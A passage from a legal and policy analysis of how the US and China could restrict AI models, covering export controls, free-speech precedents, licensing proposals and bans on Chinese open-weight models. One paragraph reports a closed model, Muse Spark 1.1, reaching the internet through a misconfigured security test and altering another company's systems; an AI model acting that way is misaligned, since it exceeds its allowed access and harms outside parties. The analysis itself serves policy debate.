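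Both provisions apply only if there is an export to control. Commerce seems to have reasoned that a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it. If the user is a foreign national inside the United States, this would be a deemed export, which requires the "release" of technology or source code.

Existing export controls have a gap for hosted models, whose users receive text and never see the weights, architecture or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also traditionally held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers, provided they can't download it. The House of Representatives apparently saw this gap too, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend controls to remote use.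 The bill hadn't become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from its answers. This is a reasonable security concern but a less convincing reading of the regulations. Harvard Law Review compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with much effort, work out much of the human-readable source code from object code, yet the regulations explicitly say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

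Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer could itself be controlled if it explained, for example, how to build a controlled cyberweapon. The user certainly receives the answer, so it has been released. But this theory would justify controls only on particular answers, and the letter restricted both models entirely. To defend a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

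Sanctions law would be an even shakier basis for restricting model weights, according to the Harvard Law Review, although American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The sanctions statute protects "informational materials", and the existing emergency order on foreign threats to American information technology is aimed at imports.

Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a hosted model isn't an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left much less for a court to decide. BIS has since narrowed its old position on cloud services, but the change concerns rented chips, where BIS can attach conditions to hardware that is actually shipped abroad. The change does little to show that a company exports a hosted model when the model answers a foreigner's question.

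### Why weights are an easier target

Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. If a developer sends the files to a customer in France, the customer gets a working copy of the model, so the government can call this an export without having to argue that the model's answers or distillation transfer the technology. The table compares the main cases, assuming Commerce has already imposed a licence requirement on the model.

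| What the developer does | Is it an export? | Does the published exclusion help? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a foreigner's prompts from its own servers | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Lets a foreign employee in the US open the weights | Probably | No |
| Sends the weights to one foreign customer | Yes | No |
| Posts the weights online for the first time | Yes, on BIS's traditional view | Probably, but Commerce could dispute it |
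| Leaves weights online that are already public | Yes, for new downloads | Yes |

The second row is uncertain because deemed exports cover only technology and source code. If a court thought weights were more like object code, a foreign employee could open them in California without a licence. But BIS classed weights as technology in 2025, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. The stakes are high because the leading laboratories depend on foreign researchers. A control on weights alone would have spared Anthropic's ordinary customers in June, but it could have locked out some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

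In the first row, Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly invoke the exclusion by arguing that it had disseminated its models widely. That argument seems weak, because selling a model's answers to millions of people doesn't make the model itself available to them. The exclusion fits open weights far better. A developer that releases open weights would have the hardest time arguing that it isn't exporting anything, but it also has the strongest argument that the export is exempt.

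Suppose an American company announces that it will publish a frontier model's weights on Monday, and on Friday the Commerce Department sends it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The letter's reference to foreign military intelligence would fit somewhat better than it did in Anthropic's case, since the release would give those services the model along with everyone else. The company would have a good argument that publication is exempt, but it could test that argument only by asking a court to act over the weekend or by publishing and risking prosecution. Most companies would probably wait, given that even Anthropic, which thought the order against it was a mistake, complied the same day.

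A court might later rule for the company, and the release would then go ahead after a delay of weeks or months. That delay could be enough if the government wanted time to repair vulnerable software or protect a short lead. To keep a model closed permanently, the government would need a new statute or a rule that survived in court.

The partial easing of 26 June offers little guidance for an open release, because Commerce could approve a list of users only while Anthropic still controlled access.

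### Requests and the voluntary review

The government can sometimes limit a release without sending a letter. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to Gold. A request avoids the difficulties about what counts as an export, and it creates no order to challenge in court. After what happened to Anthropic, a company also has good reason to take such a request seriously.

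The same month, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a more regular arrangement, in which companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review. In August, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that the detailed framework hadn't been released and might stay private. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued against formal regulation, which he thought would be obsolete within 48 hours. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an independent regulator, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, that would give companies a large say in the reviews.

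White House officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the review wouldn't cover open-weight models. Accounts differ on whose models they meant. The Bloomberg report first refers to models by Chinese rivals but later describes the decision as exempting open-weight models in general. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) infers that the exemption also covers American models, such as those of Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. This is probably right, because Cairncross said at the time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and it would be strange to review American open models while sparing Chinese ones. But no official text has confirmed it, and the original report relies on anonymous sources.

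The exemption followed a fight within the administration and with industry. Some officials had considered restricting open-weight models, partly in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against this, and MacCarthy thinks they won more than they needed. They had set out to prevent a ban and also got open models exempted from safety testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lost the argument for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

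In 2026, the United States restricted closed models but not open ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because the best models in the country were all closed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was well behind them. The government hasn't yet had to decide what to do about an American company that wants to publish the weights of a model as good as Mythos.

### Should the review cover open weights?

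MacCarthy's main argument is that a model's risks don't depend on how its developer distributes it. An outside testing company misconfigured the environment for a security test, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt the new version from the tests the old one had to face just because Meta was publishing its weights.

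Reviewers should test an open model with its safeguards removed, since some users will have it in that form. If the stripped model is harmless enough, the developer can publish it without much worry about what users do to it. If it isn't, the government and the developer learn this while they can still act. Such testing is the better reply to the objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards that the reviewers approved. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, but in that case the provider can step in.

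For the same reason, the exemption probably matters more for American models than for Chinese ones. Government testers can study a Chinese model without the developer's invitation, as they did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. But they probably could not have persuaded Moonshot to delay the release if the results had been alarming. An American developer could show its model to the same testers weeks before release, and would have good reason to listen to them if the Commerce Department might otherwise intervene by letter.

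A review also needs consequences for models that fail it. MacCarthy wants the government to ban open models that fail, and thinks it could enforce a ban by acting against hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Determined criminals might still find copies, but he expects most businesses to avoid banned models. This would work best against very large models. It would also turn a voluntary programme into a licensing system, and Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the standards and procedure for such a system. Amodei and Anthropic say they want the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided that it follows a fair process set out in law, but in June 2026 it blocked two models without such a process.

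## Can a government lawfully forbid publication, and what happened when it was tried before?

American courts have never decided whether the government can forbid a developer from publishing model weights. The closest cases concern a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, encryption programs, and files for 3D-printing guns. In each case, the US government delayed publication for months or years, but the material eventually got out. A Chinese developer would have little chance of challenging a ban in court.

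### How American courts treat a ban on publishing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the press. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. In 1931 the Supreme Court left room for rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from revealing when troopships will sail in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Requiring people to get a licence before they publish is also a prior restraint, because they can't publish until an official agrees.

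For other restrictions, the legal test depends largely on why the government objects to the material. If it objects to the material's content, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means, and the government usually loses. If it objects to what the material does, and restricts speech only as a side effect, courts apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important reason and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. If the material isn't speech, courts accept almost any sensible reason.

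*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. How narrow depends largely on which of these standards courts would apply to weights.

### Are weights speech?

The most ambitious argument for protecting language models as speech is that they are built from human expression. An essay on the legal site Lawfare calls them models of "pure speech" and concludes that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. EFF, a digital-rights group that helped fight the encryption controls of the 1990s, argues that people need access to such tools to speak freely. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) argues that a model's answers are protected because users have a right to receive information and developers exercise editorial control.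 That argument is about outputs, so it helps a company that sells hosted access at least as much as one that publishes weights.

The opposing view is that weights are more a tool than a form of expression. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly determine what a machine computes. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that weights generally don't express anything, so a limit on sharing dangerous ones targets what they do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

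Other lawyers would give AI some protection without treating it as speech. Salib, a law professor, thinks a model's answers aren't protected speech, since they don't communicate the thoughts of the user or the developer. But he notes that the First Amendment also gives weaker protection to things that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Weights might qualify for that protection.

The answer could also depend on how people use a particular set of weights. Some researchers study weights to find out how a model works, and a laboratory may publish them so that others can check its results. That laboratory would have a better claim than a company whose customers just want a cheap coding assistant. The view of weights as tools seems right about most downloads, though it probably understates their value to researchers. A court could plausibly apply intermediate scrutiny to a frontier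 release, and the government could then win if it had good evidence of danger.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In early 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government replied that the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons wherever it comes from. The government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted parts, but the magazine refused, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. On 9 March a federal district court in Wisconsin temporarily stopped publication, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

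Later that month Judge Robert Warren replaced this order with a preliminary injunction. The article was plainly speech, but he found that publishing it threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. He also weighed the risk of wrongly infringing the magazine's rights against the risk that a mistaken ruling in its favor could help bring about a nuclear war.

The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never decided whether Warren was right. Newspapers published the secret in the meantime, so the government dropped the case and The Progressive ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days.

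This precedent helps a government that wants to stop a release, because it shows that a judge may block even pure speech if the danger seems great enough. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes applies strongly to weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Weights may also be useful sooner than the article was, since Morland's readers would still have needed plutonium and a factory, while someone with enough hardware can run a downloaded model straight away. But Warren was a single trial judge, and he relied on a statute that lets the government ask for such injunctions, while Congress has passed no such statute for AI.

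The injunction against The Progressive became pointless because other people could work out the bomb's design independently. They couldn't work out a model's exact weights, but a competitor could publish a similar model. Given the current gap between open and closed models, a ban that lasted as long as the injunction might end at about the time an equivalent model appeared elsewhere.

### Encryption source code

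In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish the program online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, as the news outlet SAN (2026) explains.

Bernstein sued, and a federal judge agreed with him that code was speech. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also agreed, but its reasoning was narrower than "code is speech" suggests, as the Third Circuit noted when it reviewed the encryption cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. It expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The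 dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool".

The majority also objected that the licensing system gave officials broad discretion, let them delay decisions indefinitely, and didn't let applicants challenge a refusal in court. These objections may apply to model weights better than the majority's reasoning about source code does, because an AI licensing system could easily have the same faults. However, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, regulators loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the suit ended without a final ruling on appeal.

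Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs that showed how computers work. The Sixth Circuit took his side in 2000 and went further than the Ninth. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also has a practical function, the court thought intermediate scrutiny was the right test. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed that test, and by then the government had relaxed them.

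*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about DVDs, is more worrying for open-weight developers. The defendant had posted software that unlocked encrypted discs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through both source code and object code, but it upheld the ban on distributing the software because the ban targeted the software's ability to decrypt a disc. A government could make much the same argument for banning weights that can break into computer networks.

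### Why the United States relaxed its encryption controls

Companies could sell strong encryption freely inside the United States but generally had to weaken it for export, often by limiting its keys to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and an attacker can simply try every possible one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 128-bit key has

2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

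times as many as a 40-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key in eight days using ordinary idle computers.

Foreign supply undermined the policy first. The mathematics of strong encryption was in textbooks, and companies outside the United States sold products that used it. American controls therefore did little to stop foreign banks or spies from getting good encryption, but they shifted sales to foreign companies.

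Source code was also hard to contain because the government didn't restrict the export of printed code. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, as a book, which anyone could legally mail overseas. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The government also told Junger that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to put the same code online.

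American software companies pressed hard for looser export rules because online shopping was growing and firms such as Netscape and Microsoft had to offer foreigners less secure browsers than they sold at home. Bernstein's suit added to the pressure. According to SAN, the first ruling in his favour pushed President Clinton to issue an order in November 1996 that moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list.

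In January 2000 the US government let companies export most retail encryption after a single review. People could post open-source encryption code if they told the government where it was. This rule was close to the "export as soon as you report" treatment that China promised open-source AI in 2026. No court had forced the United States to give up its controls, and the lawsuits were not the only reason it did. The controls were also failing to keep encryption from foreigners and were costing American companies sales.

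### How far the encryption story applies to AI

Once online, model weights spread as easily as encryption software did, but they are much harder to recreate from scratch. A competent programmer could write an encryption program on a home computer from a published algorithm, while recreating a frontier model from a full description still takes thousands of advanced chips, a huge amount of data and a skilled team. Few organisations have these, so a government has only a few developers to watch.

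The printed-book loophole wouldn't work either. Suppose a publisher stored each weight of Kimi K3.1 Pro in half a byte, printed it as a single character and fitted 3,000 characters on a page:

(2.8 × 10¹²) / 3,000 ≈ 930 million pages

A developer could still print its training methods, which would mostly help readers who already had the chips.

Whether a foreign substitute exists depends on how good the restricted model is. If an American company wanted to publish a model no better than the best Chinese open model, a ban would achieve as little as the encryption controls did. But if the model were well ahead of every open rival, foreigners would have no substitute for a while. The analogy with encryption is therefore weaker for these more advanced models, which governments have the most reason to restrict.

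Commercial pressure against controls would probably be weaker too than it was in the case of encryption. Encryption controls damaged products that large American firms wanted to sell everywhere. The leading AI companies mostly sell hosted access, so a control on publishing weights would not affect their main business and might even protect it from free competitors. Chip makers, cloud companies and start-ups have some influence and would object, as Nvidia and the Little Tech Association did in 2026, but they would be asking the government to let a developer give away a product that its rivals charge for.

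### Files for printing guns

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for a printable plastic pistol, arguing that posting them online exported them without a licence. The Commerce Department could use the same theory against model weights. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to lift the restriction while the case continued, citing national security. The Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication, though several states then sued to stop it.

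The State Department kept the files off the company's website for about five years without a final ruling that this was constitutional. People had made many copies before the takedown, so the files never disappeared. The delay would have been far more effective if the government had acted before the first upload, as it could with a model.

New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who wasn't a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed sued again and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use." Whoever claims protection must show that the particular use is expressive. The company had argued that all code was protected and listed its file types, without explaining what anyone used them to express. It had declined the trial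 judge's invitation to add more detail.

Although this lower court ruling concerned guns, its test applies fairly naturally to model weights. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection, provided they can convince judges that their code is expressive. An open-weight developer would benefit from filing evidence from researchers who study its models. Defense Distributed's complaint included no equivalent evidence.

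The court also rejected a claim that New Jersey's law was too vague, because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even if sometimes a hard one. By the same reasoning, a ban on weights that pass a specified hacking test would probably be clear enough, while a ban on "dangerous" models that didn't define the term would be easier to challenge.

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. The company says in its petition (Defense Distributed, 2026) that appeals courts disagree about whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something or requires further signs of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the case as of 2 December. If the justices took it and adopted the company's broader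 test, open-weight developers would have an easier first step in court, though they could still lose once a judge weighed the danger.

### A licence with free-speech safeguards

Congress could write a licensing law before the courts settle whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the answer is unclear and argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections regardless. Such a law would have a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech, and it would restrain officials even if a court decided they aren't.

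The Supreme Court set out several such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* lists clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court and a burden of proof on the government.

For example, a law might require developers to submit any model that scores above a published threshold for hacking ability 30 days before release. Officials would have 14 days to approve or object, and if they missed the deadline, the developer could publish. If they objected, they would have to persuade a judge that the release was dangerous. The numbers are illustrative. The important difference from the June 2026 order is that the government, rather than Anthropic or its customers, would have to go to court.

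The deadlines are the hardest part to get right. Testers may need longer than two weeks to find out what a new model can do, and a judge has less expertise than they do. The government may also have secret evidence, such as an unpatched flaw that the model found, which it would have to show the judge in private. A nervous judge might grant one extension after another, for the reason Warren gave in 1979. Even so, the government would have to explain itself to someone outside the executive branch.

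A licensing law wouldn't stop officials from pressuring AI companies informally. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can already punish an AI company without fixed rules or published reasons. It reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said export controls would probably return for a company that doesn't "cooperate".

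### Sanctions law and the Legion suit

Developers have a separate protection if the government uses sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president emergency economic powers, but a provision known as the Berman Amendment bars the president from using them to control "informational materials". Congress meant things like books and films, and later made clear that electronic formats count. In 2020 federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

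Published weights might qualify for this protection because they are information in a file, but no court has said so. The government would argue that people use them as a machine. As Harvard Law Review notes, the protection also doesn't apply to the Export Control Reform Act, the main basis for the order against Fable and Mythos. A developer facing export controls would therefore have to rely on the exclusion for published material or the Constitution.

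*Legion Legaltech v. United States* might have tested some of this. Legion makes software for lawyers and employs some Canadian engineers in Canada. It sued on 23 June 2026 after losing access to Fable, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded both the export-control and the emergency-powers statutes. Legion also claimed that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, but it made no First Amendment argument.

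Legion dropped the suit in early July, after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The court never ruled on the merits. Bernstein's case had ended similarly, after the government relaxed its rules before judges finished deciding whether they were lawful. The government may well have had reasons other than avoiding a ruling for backing down both times, but its powers remain largely untested as a result.

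### Could China act faster?

An American developer can challenge the government in court, but the result can be uncertain, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over being labelled a supply-chain risk shows. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the label illegal and "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a related case, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case was about weights, but they suggest that judges will examine such decisions and may still defer to the government.

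Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and they sometimes win ordinary disputes over fines or permits. But China's courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution's promise of free speech, and they work under the leadership of the Communist Party. So a judge would be very unlikely to order the release of a model that the central government considered a security risk. A developer that needs officials' goodwill to get its next licence would also have little reason to sue.

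The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market within hours, and the Chinese government could hardly act much faster. But an American developer could seek an emergency ruling within days, and officials would have to give a legal basis for the ban and probably some evidence. The Chinese government could keep a model closed for as long as it liked without explaining why.

Informal pressure probably works better in China too, since American companies can refuse a request and fight any order that follows. China is therefore better placed to impose a lasting ban at short notice, while the United States could more easily manage a delay of weeks or months than a lasting ban. If a rival was about to publish a similar model, such a delay might be the most either government could usefully achieve.

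## Can a country keep out open models published abroad?

A government can keep foreign open-weight models off its own computers and can probably persuade most large companies to drop them, but it can't stop the files from entering the country. A foreign developer can ignore the letters and injunctions that might delay a domestic one, so the government has to act on those it can reach, such as its own officials, the companies that host models and the businesses that use them.

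The United States faced this problem in 2026 with Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, but the figure also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines.

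### Government devices and purchases

A ban on government use binds the fewest people and is the easiest to enforce. On 24 July 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies could ask for exceptions, for example to protect an essential function. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for their own systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian order is broader because it also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models.

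The order also requires many contractors to check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work and to report any use within three business days of finding it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal data and could send officials' prompts to China. An agency running the weights on its own server would avoid those risks. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or security flaws, but the research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

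The order doesn't stop an agency from running Kimi or Qwen, or a contractor from using DeepSeek for private customers. Buyers also may not know which model a product is built on. When the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March, the model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

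Some members of Congress want to cover more developers. The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill, would require officials to list models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that agencies couldn't use without an exemption. ThePrint reports that a developer could get off the list by proving that no adversary controlled or influenced its technology. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar all Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

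### Blacklists and sanctions

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies to which Americans may not export controlled technology without a licence. It restricts a listed company's suppliers more than its users, since someone who downloads its open model isn't sending the company anything.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, but its models have spread anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi, and that its chief executive said they had helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the list in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

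Treasury sanctions can go further and forbid Americans to do any business with a company. Sanctions on Moonshot would probably stop large American cloud companies from offering Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot's licence requires them to sign a separate agreement with it. A business that ran its own copy wouldn't need such an agreement, and could also invoke the protection for "informational materials" in sanctions law.

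Chinese companies can challenge some blacklists in American courts. Alibaba contested its inclusion on a Pentagon list of alleged military companies, and in October a federal judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

### Rules on foreign information technology

The Commerce Department can also forbid transactions involving information technology from countries it considers adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Such a rule binds private American buyers and sellers directly, so it could do much more than the Entity List to keep American businesses from using Chinese models.

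The department circulated draft rules of this kind for Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who didn't want to stifle innovation blocked the draft, so its exact scope is unknown. A rule about commercial transactions could cover cloud companies, software vendors and their customers. It would be harder to apply to a student who downloads a model for free, or to a foreign product with a Chinese model hidden inside.

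### Liability for hosts

The White House considered an executive order that would allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. If this meant a literal guarantee, few companies would accept the terms, because nobody can rule out every flaw in a large model.

Pressure on hosts would affect many businesses that never handle the model files themselves. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service and says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. Making hosts liable would work best against very large models, though a company with its own data centre could still run them.

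The government dropped this proposal too. In June 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed a milder version, in which the Commerce Department would write security-testing practices that cloud companies could comply with when hosting models from untrusted developers.

### A ban on possession or use

The broadest measure would apply to everyone in the country, including people who already have the files. *Where the Weight Lies*, an essay by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026), examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

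Officials would first have to define which models a ban covers. They could list the exact files and identify each by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy would no longer match. Officials could instead ban everything derived from a Chinese model, but then they would have to decide what counts as derived. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The American coding company Cursor has already built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A model trained only on Kimi's answers would be even harder to classify, because it would contain none of Kimi's weights.

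The government would then have to find the users. It could block DeepSeek's website and app, though people could get around this with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. A company running weights on its own machines sends no prompts to an outside provider, so the government could see little without inspecting the company. Firms with auditors and government customers would probably obey anyway, but criminals and determined hobbyists could keep their copies at little risk.

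The United States hasn't tried such a ban on an AI model. Even an enforceable ban would face free-speech challenges at least as serious as those to a ban on publication.

### The American debate in 2026

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July revived the proposals that officials had dropped in 2025. By then, some opponents of restrictions had left the administration, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. One of Axios's sources said leading AI laboratories or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he hadn't discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration.

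Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. Bessent then wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in such cases, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. Under this approach, the government could punish Moonshot for how it built a model without objecting to the publication of its weights.

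Technology companies were still worried about a ban. Fortune (2026) reports that on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose one and share an open letter. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had signed the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By August it had about 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

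The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They acknowledged that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they said defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a closed developer might miss. They asked the government to fund computing and shared data, avoid premature restrictions on open models, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws.

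The letter never mentions China, although the dispute was about Chinese models. This made it easier for companies to sign if they wanted to defend open weights without defending Moonshot. Many signatories also had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many backers wanted to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what independent experts think, though the signatories' arguments may still be right.

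The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban. Mullin signed the DeepSeek order on the same day as the letter, but the public notice didn't appear until October. In August the administration exempted open-weight models from its voluntary safety tests. In September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a warning that accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation but imposed no restrictions. Congress meanwhile advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

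By early December the US government had announced no general restriction on private companies' use of Chinese weights. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, describes a milder plan to make companies list the Chinese models they use on their websites, though it was unclear whether the plan had much support. On 20 November two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in all federal systems and contract work, and in sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

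Political pressure may lead some companies to stop using foreign models even without a law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, makes its own Grok models, so the switch may be easier for Cursor than for most companies.

The government has also tried to slow the development of future Chinese models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The November rule on renting chips threatens this access. It doesn't affect weights that are already public, but it may delay the next ones for everybody, which no restriction on American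 users could do.

Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers and that their plans for AI are unclear. A ban on government use seems the most likely to return, since the FIREWALL Act has sponsors from both parties.

### Should a country try to keep the models out?

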